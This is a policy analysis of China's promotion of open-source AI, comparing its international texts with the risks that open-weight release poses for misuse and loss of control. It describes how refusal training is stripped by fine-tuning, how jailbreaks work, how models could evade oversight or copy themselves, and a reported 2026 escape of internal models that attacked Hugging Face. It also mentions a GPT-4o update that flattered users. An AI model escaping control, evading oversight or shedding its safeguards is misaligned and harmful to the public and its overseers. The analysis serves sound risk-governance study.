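# China's promotion of open-source AI and the risks of misuse and loss of control

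## What does releasing a model's weights change for misuse and loss of control?

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, have released many of their strongest models this way. China's government promotes "open source" AI abroad as a way to share the technology with poorer countries. The Chinese term, 开源, covers weights, code, developer communities and platforms. In its international texts, the government also calls on the world to prevent misuse of AI and loss of control over it. These aims are in tension because a developer who publishes a model gives up most of the means of controlling what happens to it. Hall observed in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of the Chinese models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The question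 is whether China's proposals, its domestic rules and its companies' own policies reconcile open release with protection against the gravest risks.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that runs it. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, so they hold whatever the model has learned. They are also the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

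When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers. Users send requests through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), and the company's systems handle every request. Users of a downloadable model copy the weights to their own computer or a rented cloud account, and can then run the model without the company's involvement. As a middle option, some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the company's servers.

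People often call downloadable models "open source", but most are less open than the term implies. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that places few demands on users. Most AI developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. Such restrictions are hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, pointed to allegations that Llama models had served Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Possession of the weights matters more for risk than the label or the licence, because the weights are what a person needs to run and alter the model.

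### What changes on release

Developers protect a hosted model partly through the service around it. These service-level safeguards include filtering requests and answers, watching for patterns of abuse, checking who customers are and banning accounts. Developers also train model-level safeguards into the weights, most commonly by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

People who download a model's weights do not get the safeguards that the developer runs on its own service. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) called trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The filter still has some use because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated abusers and gives honest companies a safeguard to build on.

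A released model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with further training. An attacker collects examples in which the model complies with harmful requests and fine-tunes on them until the refusals stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the safety-trained model itself produced these examples when prompted. Researchers have had modest success in making safeguards harder to remove. Inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, each of which is one adjustment to the weights. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps.

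Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate knowledge the model never had. Bengio and colleagues reported that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than such defences. But a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them once researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. It is also unclear whether filtering the data can separate skills as closely entwined as attacking and defending a computer network.

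Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident and not notice. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and standard tests often miss the change.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A company that hosts a model can spot a customer who spends a week probing for ways to attack a power grid, but one that has published the weights sees download counts at best. Researchers have developed watermarks and other ways to trace models derived from a released one, but common alterations can make them undetectable.

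Products built on a released model, and modified versions of those products, inherit the original model's flaws, such as a weakness to certain attacks. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

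A developer also cannot take back a release. Casper and colleagues compared two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month, and it had no comparable way to withdraw that model. Sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find the file elsewhere.

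Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. None mentioned training the models to resist tampering, and only the gpt-oss report described tests in which the developer deliberately tried to remove the safeguards. Other companies may have taken such steps without reporting them, but outsiders have no way to tell.

### Misuse

Misuse means people deliberately using a model to cause harm, for example to break into computer systems or to make a biological or chemical weapon. People who attempt this with a copy of the model's weights avoid three obstacles they would face with a model hosted by a company. They don't have to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals), avoid detection while using it, or start again when the company blocks the jailbreak or closes their account.

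Releasing a model's weights also allows a division of labour. Tse and colleagues distinguished four kinds of actor, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's own, and argued that the important thing is how they interact. A skilled team needs to strip a model's safeguards only once and can then upload the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models require substantial computing power and expertise, which limits this somewhat, so Tse and colleagues expected the risk at the frontier (the highest level of general capability at the time) to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. This limit is weaker where attackers can rent the computing power.

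The best-documented harm comes from image models. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Much less harm has been documented from weapons and large cyberattacks. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The record may also be incomplete, because much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' analyses of their own services, and nobody can do the same analysis for a model running on private machines.

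Hosted models can be misused too. Attackers still get past their safeguards at a high rate, and customers have used companies' own fine-tuning services to override refusals. But unlike a developer that has released a model's weights, a company hosting a model can respond to the misuse.

### Loss of control

Unlike misuse, loss of control need not involve a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues defined it as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction. Loss of control would require three things. The system would need the capability to undermine control, for instance by evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking people's countermeasures. It would need a propensity to use that capability,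 either because someone directed it to or because training gave it goals its makers did not intend. And people would have to deploy it where it had enough access and permissions to do damage.

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone change the model's propensities. It also lets anyone connect the model to bank accounts, cloud servers or industrial equipment without the developer's knowledge. Publishing the weights does not by itself make the model more capable, though later fine-tuning may.

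The larger effect is on what people can do once something has gone wrong. If a hosted model behaves dangerously, the company can patch it, cut off its access to tools or stop running it. The developer of an open model cannot do this for every copy, because copies run on other people's machines, many of them unknown to the developer. An open model could also copy itself more easily, because its weights are already on public websites, while a closed model would first have to get its weights off the company's servers.

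Tse and colleagues, however, deliberately left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because, they said, there is no substantial evidence for the effect. They said they would add it if evidence appeared. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes its own models' weights and so has a stake in the answer. Still, their position is reasonable for a model well below the frontier. If a model cannot hide its actions, sustain a long plan or resist being switched off, people can regain control of it with little trouble, however many copies exist. Being unable to recall such a model therefore matters far more for misuse than for loss of control.

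How long that reassurance lasts depends on how capable open models become. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By the summer, that judgement looked less secure. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recounted in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out after escaping internal testing. No one had published those models' weights, so the incident does not support the idea that loss of control begins with openness. It fits the view that the most capable systems, which are mostly closed, deserve the closest watch. But Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If a capability that causes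 trouble inside a laboratory later appears in a downloadable model, no one will be able to use the remedies the laboratory had.

### What openness offers

Most of the benefits of releasing weights also come from the loss of central control. A hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside company can run an open model on its own premises. A group that could never afford to train a model can adapt an open one to a minority language that large companies have neglected. Bengio and colleagues regarded open weights as critical if most of the world is to take part in developing AI, and thought that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

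Price is part of the appeal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave figures for one long cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run cost roughly $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic. At advertised prices it cost an estimated $46 with one open model, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users of open weights also gain independence, since no provider can alter or withdraw the model on which their work relies. (Low prices help attackers as well.)

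Outside inspection has already taught researchers a good deal about safety. They learned how shallow refusal training is largely by examining the internals of downloadable models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recalled that in some models a single direction in the model's internal activity governs refusal, and removing it removes the behaviour. Inspection does not guarantee that anyone finds or repairs a flaw, but it provides evidence besides the developer's word.

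Defenders use open models too. The team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and security staff can run such tools on their own networks without depending on a few suppliers. A developer can provide some of these benefits before deciding whether to publish the weights, by giving vetted defenders early access to a hosted model or letting approved researchers examine the weights. Thinking Machines, an American company that sells hosted fine-tuning, argued that such a service provides most of the benefits of openness. But its customers still depend on the provider, and independence may be the main attraction of open models for a government or company that fears losing access.

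### Marginal risk

Many researchers judge a model's release by its marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to the danger that existing models and other tools already pose. It is not enough to ask whether the model could do harm, since a search engine could too.

Thinking Machines applied this reasoning when it released its Inkling model in 2026. The company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered versions did no better than open models that people could already download, so Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk, even though anyone could remove the model's refusals.

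If Inkling had been released before those other models, the same test scores would have indicated a larger risk. The result depends on when the model was released as well as what it can do, so a developer near the frontier cannot apply it to its own model. If only closed models have a certain capability, releasing the weights of a model that has it lets attackers use that capability without a company's safeguards. Delaying the release is useful even if a similar open model will eventually appear, because defenders with access to the closed models can spend the intervening months fixing the vulnerabilities those models reveal.

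The choice of comparison can also determine an assessment's result. A new open model may look unremarkable next to the best closed one, but the closed model has filters and monitoring that the open one lacks. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so successive developers can each truthfully show that they added very little risk, while no single developer's assessment would record the combined increase. Bengio and colleagues warned that such small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

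## What do China's international texts promise about open-source AI?

The risk that accumulates across releases depends partly on how many developers publish their weights, which governments can influence. China's government has encouraged open-source AI in international texts since October 2023, mostly as a matter of fairness between rich and poor countries. Over three years, it discussed the subject at greater length and in more detail, but also attached more conditions. The texts are proposals or statements without legal force, except for one treaty that founds an organisation.

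Four of the texts appear in both Chinese and English in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a filing to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The two versions sometimes differ in how much the government seems to promise.

### The first calls, 2023 and 2024

Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It has no signatories and imposes no duties. It mentions open source once, in a paragraph about equality. There the government stated that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and called on the world to share AI knowledge and make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source ...". The government also opposed exclusive groups of countries, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive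 measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

Taken literally, this is the broadest request in the series. "AI technologies" could cover weights, code, training data and training methods, and the sentence has no exception for dangerous or commercially valuable ones. Elsewhere in the Initiative, the government asked that AI always remain under human control. The Chinese version is milder, with 鼓励 ("encourage") in place of "call for". It encourages people everywhere to "open-source AI technologies", using "open-source" as a verb, and doesn't mention the public or any terms.

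In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution initiated by China on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries get the skills, equipment and institutions to develop and use AI. Such resolutions are recommendations, but the Assembly adopted this one by consensus (China Daily, 2026), so it has broader backing than anything China has issued alone. In later texts China's government has cited it as a basis for capacity-building in general, without tying it to open source.

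The same month, the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Neither the Chinese nor the English version mentions open source. The declaration favours a spirit of openness, exchanges of research resources, technology transfer and fewer technical barriers, all of which a company could contribute to without letting anyone download a model.

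China mentioned open source again in September 2024, in the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which was also a proposal by China alone. The plan consists of five goals for the world and ten actions that China offered to take. None of the goals mentions open source, but in the fourth action the government wrote that Chinese AI industries and industrial alliances were "ready" to build open-source communities with other countries "in a responsible manner". The government was describing companies' willingness to build communities, which might share models but might equally share software tools, data sets or advice.

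### Communities and platforms, 2025

Open source became a separate topic in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which WAIC published in July 2025. The fifth of the plan's thirteen items deals largely with open source. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the conference adopted the plan, and representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations attended the opening. However, the plan has no signatories, and the usual wording in its English version is "we need to". Four months later, the Chinese government included the plan in its UN filing as part of China's own contribution.

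Item 5 of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), in the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on countries to build cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable" open-source platforms, and to share basic resources openly. The stated benefits are lower barriers to innovation, less duplicated investment and easier access to AI services. The item also calls for a compliance system for open source, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, open sharing of technical and API documentation, compatible products, and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources.

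The original 2023 Initiative encouraged the open-sourcing of AI technologies without qualification, whereas the plan allows that some technology may be too sensitive to share. The plan does not specify which technology or who decides.

China's premier, Li Qiang, told the same conference that China actively promotes open-source development and would work with other countries on software and hardware. The conference also launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative, the only text in the series devoted entirely to open source. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) gives a three-sentence summary of it. The initiative is meant to draw on the global open-source community, encourage joint development and shared governance, and speed up the practical use of "responsible AI". It also combines respect for intellectual property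 with the aim of using open source to bridge digital divides. The summary mentions no signatories or obligations, so the initiative is best treated as a statement of intent.

Domestic policy was moving in a similar direction. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a cabinet plan for spreading AI through the economy, emphasised a flourishing open-source ecosystem. In September 2025, China took the "AI+" label abroad by proposing an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at UN headquarters in New York. By 2026, open source was something China asked of other countries and also part of how its state media presented China. Liu (2026), in *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, an article about the proposal written for the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, called China "a global leader in open-source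 AI development".

### The texts of July 2026

A year later Xi opened WAIC himself. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he made four observations on how countries should govern AI. In the first, on openness and innovation, he urged countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (开源开放、合作共享; People's Daily, 2026). He did not elaborate on the phrase and moved on to industry. His second observation was about keeping AI secure and under human control.

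A leader's speech creates no obligations, but Chinese officials learn from it what the leadership favours. In 2023, open source was a clause in a paragraph on equality, and it later became the first theme of a presidential address.

The conference also produced a fifteen-point chair's statement. Such a statement gives the host's account of a meeting and does not need approval from the governments present. Officials, executives and researchers from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but their attendance does not show that they agreed with every point. The third point describes open source and openness as "vital pathways" to inclusive AI development (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). It also calls for encouraging open-source ecosystems "in a responsible manner", developing international open-source communities and sharing research outcomes and technical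 experience.

The third point also contains two reservations. Sharing should rest on "sound intellectual property protection", an idea already present in the 2025 open-source initiative, and countries should "respect the independent choices of enterprises". The statement does not specify which choices, but the natural reading is that a company may decide whether to publish a model. If so, the chair's statement sets a weaker expectation for developers than the 2023 Initiative appeared to set, and Alibaba or DeepSeek could keep its next model closed without departing from the statement.

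On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and other government departments issued an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Summaries in state media and a legal database give the plan's headings and some of its aims, but not its clauses. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) listed eight initiatives, including "open-source ecosystem sharing". The others concern data, computing power, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for good. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan encourages countries to build international open-source communities together and to foster an ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed".

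Chinese ministries issued this plan, so they can act on it without waiting for other countries, for example by paying for a platform or organising exchanges between developers. The summaries do not mention a budget, a deadline or a responsible department for the open-source initiative.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at WAIC in 2025. On July 16, 2026, the day before the next conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will have its headquarters in the city, and any country may join. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial,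 safe and fair direction". The chair's statement put more weight on development, with the stated aim of narrowing the AI divide by helping countries of the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to build their capacity to develop, use and govern AI.

The first signatories came mostly from Asia and Africa. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counted 12 Asian and 10 African members, and also named Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on July 30 and 31, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The organization had 38 founding members by November 9, according to a Foreign Ministry briefing reported in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*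 (2026).

WAICO is the only project in the series based on a treaty. When a treaty requires ratification, a country is normally bound to carry it out only after it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. China was the first to ratify, on November 6. *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), a decision by the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body of China's legislature, approves the agreement in a single sentence. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman still described the organisation as in preparation.

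Official accounts summarise the agreement but do not reproduce it. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, states that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The report also describes three areas of future work. The organisation's priority is capacity-building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' role in governing AI. As part of the matching work, it is to "encourage" members to build an open-source ecosystem together.

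In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a regional body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, listed "supporting an open-source ecosystem" among WAICO's main functions, alongside harmonising technical standards and making systems work together. Six RCC members had signed the agreement. On this account, the function belongs to WAICO itself. It would let WAICO's staff run open-source projects but would not oblige member governments or companies to publish anything.

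Sun and Zhou also reported that WAICO will be a platform for exchange and cooperation and will not place "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. How much this promise limits WAICO depends on which constraints members consider unnecessary. The phrase was presumably meant to reassure governments that feared a regulator. It also suggests that the founders did not design WAICO to decide which models developers may release. WAICO could still influence releases through its standards work if members chose to cover open models.

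### Openness as fairness

In these texts, the Chinese government argues for open source on the grounds that every country has an equal right to develop AI, so rich countries and leading companies should not be able to keep the technology to themselves. The 2023 Initiative opposed technological monopolies without naming a country or company. In 2026 Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI", and the chair's statement called for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and the "unfair distribution of power".

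Item 5 of the 2025 plan links open sharing to lower thresholds for innovation and less duplicated investment. The item does not name model weights, but they are a good example, since a university in a poor country that downloads a model does not have to pay to train one. China Daily claimed in June 2026 that China was already "significantly lowering technological barriers" for developing countries through open-source communities and joint research. It also described training as the way to turn importers of technology into independent innovators.

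The government often summarises this argument by calling AI an "international public good", but the strength of the claim varies. The Chinese version of the 2025 plan says that AI "can also be" one (也可以是), while the English version says that it is one. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) attributed to Xi the view that AI "should be" one, and presented the NDRC's plan as a way to achieve this.

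Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and if nobody can keep people from using it. Published weights come close to this definition, but hosted models don't, because their owners can charge for access or refuse it. Chinese diplomats use the phrase more loosely, for things that a country provides to the world, so an official can call AI a public good without implying that anyone should be able to download it. When Xi told WAIC in 2026 that China was committed to providing public goods relating to AI, he went on to list the 2023 Initiative, the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan, the AI+ initiative and WAICO, but he did not mention any Chinese model.

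Free weights do not provide the computers, electricity or engineers needed to use them. Both the 2025 plan and the NDRC's plan reflect this by combining open source with measures on computing power, data and training. The government does not claim that openness alone would close the gap.

It is less clear whether fairness requires publishing the strongest models. Much of the benefit for poorer countries could come from models too weak to be dangerous. A clinic that needs medical leaflets translated loses little if a developer withholds a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Countries with few security specialists might also suffer most if attackers got hold of such a model, a risk missing from the texts' case for openness. But a rule that allowed developers to publish only weaker models would leave most countries renting the best ones from foreign companies, and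 China's government objects to that kind of dependence. The principle of equal rights sets no obvious limit on sharing, so any limit would have to come from a separate judgement about risk.

The argument about independence also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release new weights. A country can go on using weights it has already downloaded, but its models would soon fall behind if the companies stopped releasing new ones. None of the texts includes a promise that the releases will continue.

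### Offers with numbers, and encouragement without them

The Chinese government's firmest promises concern training and services. In its 2024 capacity-building plan, the government said it "will" hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, but only that it "is ready to" cooperate on laboratories, data and AI models. The Chinese text makes the same distinction, between 将 (will) and 愿 (is willing to). The phrase about open-source communities uses the weaker form and refers to Chinese industry.

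Xi's offers in 2026 follow the same pattern. He announced 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years. China would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the League of Arab States. It would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather. Other governments can check whether China delivers these, but Xi set no comparable target for open source, such as a number of models, a date or a sum of money. MAZU is a finished system that China supplies to its partners, and Xi did not describe it as open source.

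The texts only encourage open-source AI. That encouragement can still matter in China, where companies pay close attention to what the leadership praises. A foreign government can also quote the texts when asking Chinese companies for access, but they would not give it grounds for complaint if a company refused.

### Does "open source" include frontier weights?

The texts never define open source. Neither the word "weights" nor the phrase "open-source models" appears in any of the four documents that China filed with the UN, in Xi's 2026 speech or in the chair's statement. The chair's statement discusses "frontier models" in its eighth point, which is about threats to critical infrastructure and does not mention openness.

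The 2023 phrase "AI technologies" is broad enough to include the weights of the most capable models. The "basic resources" in the 2025 plan may include them too, though that phrase could equally mean data or computing power. The plan gives more modest examples, such as technical documentation and API documentation, and companies with closed models also publish API documentation for their customers. A laboratory can likewise share the "research outcomes and technical experience" mentioned in the chair's statement by publishing a paper, without releasing any weights.

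Developers can therefore cite the texts to support very different decisions. A company that published the weights of a frontier model could cite the 2023 Initiative. A company that withheld the weights but released some software tools and a technical report could cite the 2025 plan's examples and the chair's respect for companies' choices. If the government wanted to stop a release, it could call the weights "sensitive".

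One text that China helped to bring about does mention models. A week after WAIC, China hosted a forum on AI in Chengdu for the members of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific Rim economies that includes the United States. In their joint statement, the members of APEC (2026) encouraged one another to support open-source models and projects (开源模型和项目) that have strong safeguards in development and deployment, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. The members share this position, so it cannot be read as China's alone. The statement also does not distinguish between a small translation model and a frontier system. The deployment safeguards it calls for are much harder to maintain once anyone can run a model's weights.

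## Do these texts connect open release with frontier-risk safeguards?

The APEC statement puts open-source models and safeguards in the same sentence, which is rare. In its own international texts, China's government usually encourages open source in one passage and warns of misuse or loss of control in another. The warnings can be read to cover open models, since none exempts them. But a developer about to publish a powerful model would also need to know, at least, what to test and what result should stop the release.

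Four questions show how closely each text connects open release with safeguards. Does it promote open source? Does it mention misuse or loss of control? Does it make support for openness depend on some protection against those risks? Does it set a condition for releasing weights, such as a test, a capability threshold, a staged release or a decision by a named body?

| Text | Promotes open source? | Names misuse or loss of control? | Links the two? | Sets a condition for releasing weights? |
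|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Yes | Yes: misuse by terrorists and criminals, and human control | No | No |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Yes, in item 5 | Misuse, in item 10; "controllability" only as a general aim | Weakly: safety guidelines for open-source communities | No; "non-sensitive" has no definition |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Yes, in one line | Yes, both | No | No |
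| Chair's statement, July 2026 | Yes, in point 3 | Yes: malicious use and human control | Weakly: "in a responsible manner" | No; point 8 asks for guardrails but does not mention openness |
| Cooperation plan, July 2026 (summaries) | Yes | Neither; "AI safety governance" is a separate heading | Weakly: a "secure, and well-governed" ecosystem | None reported |
| Ethics action plan, July 2026 (summaries) | Only for tools that make AI safer or fairer | Neither; it favours regulation based on risk | Open source appears as an aid to safety | None reported |
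| WAICO's stated aims, 2026 | Yes | Neither; "safe" is a general aim | No | No |

None of the seven sets a condition for releasing weights. Where a link exists, it amounts to an adjective or a short phrase.

### Equal weight for development and security

The 2023 Initiative set the pattern of addressing open release and safeguards separately. In the preamble, the Chinese government urged countries to give equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重) and described some of AI's risks as hard to foresee. Later, it encouraged open-sourcing in one passage and asked for human control over AI and joint action against misuse in others.

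*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) connects this kind of language to Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Webster thinks China's government knows the two can conflict and insists on having both. That may be a sensible attitude for a government, but giving development and security equal weight does not determine whether a company should publish a model that can break into computer networks.

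### The safety language in item 5

The 2025 Action Plan has the most detailed wording on open-source safety. Item 5 of the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contains four phrases that could in principle restrain a release: "secure, reliable" platforms, a compliance system for open source, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources.

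The words "secure, reliable" describe platforms where people find and exchange models and code. A platform can protect its files from tampering and stay online while distributing a model that helps people build weapons. Securing the platform protects the people who download from it but does little for anyone they might attack.

Among software developers, "open-source compliance" usually means obeying licences, for example by crediting the original authors, so a compliance system might deal mostly with intellectual property. It could also include rules on dangerous capabilities, but the plan does not specify what the system would cover.

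The guidelines for open-source communities are the most promising of the four, because people in those communities publish and modify models. But the Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both safety and security. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan 2026) notes that Chinese AI documents switch between the two English words, not always logically. The guidelines could therefore cover how to handle a model with dangerous abilities, or the older and more familiar problem of keeping malicious code out of shared software.

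Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) took a more generous view. It counted the compliance system and the guidelines among the plan's safety provisions, and saw a growing view that safety should be part of open-source ecosystems. This is a fair reading of the plan's direction, since the drafters attached the word "safety" to open source, which the 2023 Initiative had not done. But Concordia AI also noted that nobody had publicly named a government body to carry out the plan or explained how it would work. A year later, neither the compliance system nor the guidelines reappeared in Xi's speech or the chair's statement.

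### Could "non-sensitive" exclude frontier weights?

The word "non-sensitive" could exclude some models. Weights are a technology resource in the ordinary sense, and a government could reasonably call a model sensitive if it helped novices make biological weapons. On this reading, the plan calls for the free flow of most models but would allow governments to withhold the most dangerous.

The wording only modestly supports this. The phrase comes at the end of a sentence about making products compatible with one another, some way from any mention of risk. The plan also asks countries to let non-sensitive resources flow but doesn't tell them to stop sensitive ones. A developer that published a dangerous model would go beyond what item 5 requests but would not break any rule in it.

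Technology can also be sensitive for reasons unrelated to misuse or loss of control, and governments often restrict exports to protect a military or commercial lead. Such a restriction might cover a valuable but harmless chip design but not a dangerous model that rivals could already match. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, noticed the same ambiguity in press reports that China might restrict access to some of its open models. She wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference, that it was unclear whether the discussion came from concern about AI's behaviour or about know-how leaking abroad.

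"Non-sensitive" is currently only a caveat. To work as a safeguard, it would need a definition based on what a model can do, and someone responsible for applying that definition before publication.

### Why tracing a service misses a downloaded copy

Item 10 of the plan covers general safety measures. It calls for timely risk assessment, "categorized and tiered" management (stricter handling for riskier systems), a system for testing AI, sharing of threat information, and emergency response. It also proposes exploring "traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse and abuse.

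Traceability works for a hosted model because the provider can link each request to an account. If the police find that someone used AI to write malicious software, they can ask the provider to search its records.

The developer has no such records when someone runs a downloaded copy. Any logs belong to the user, the person the police would want to trace. The developer may be able to show that the model was its own, but not who used it.

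Some use of open models would still be traceable, because many people reach them through a company that hosts a copy. This matters most for very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), judged that developers would have to use K3 through Moonshot or another host because their own devices could not run it. If the host's country required records, investigators could trace those users, but not a criminal group or foreign agency with enough hardware to run the model privately.

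Of the other measures in item 10, testing, tiering and secure development standards apply before release, so they could protect the public from an open model as well as a closed one. Emergency response comes after release, when the publisher of an open model can do little except warn people and help them defend themselves.

For open weights, a "timely" risk assessment would have to take place before publication. A sympathetic reader could treat this as implied, since it follows from the technology, but the plan does not specify the timing, who would do the testing, or what should happen if a model failed.

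Warnings about two more specific risks were available to the drafters, but the plan mentions neither. Concordia AI reported that Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, told the same conference that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control.

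### Openness and control in Xi's speech

A year later, Xi raised open source in his observation on openness and innovation, and human control in the next observation, on risk. In the latter, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. At the end of the speech, he also called for constant refinement of measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not explicitly connect any of this with open source.

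Webster argued against reading the speech's line on open source as an unqualified endorsement of open weights, because a demand for control follows directly after it. He took the speech to reflect a tension that the government has not resolved. His reading is persuasive as an account of priorities, but the speech does not state the link, so readers have to infer that the demand for control applies to open source.

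The line on open source may not have been mainly about models. ASPI traced Xi's phrase 开源开放 ("open source and openness") to China's 2017 national AI plan, which predates today's language models, and found that Xinhua had used it in March 2026 when discussing AI chip design. ASPI concluded that the phrase was vague enough for the government to exclude frontier models if it needed to. Webster agreed about the history but thought the phrase now refers to open weights, among other things.

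Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found another hint near the end, where Xi, before mentioning loss of control, quoted an old saying that a wise person adapts as times change. Sheehan took this to suggest that the current plan, including support for open source, could change if the technology did, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. He also would have expected a stronger endorsement of open source if the leadership were fully committed to it.

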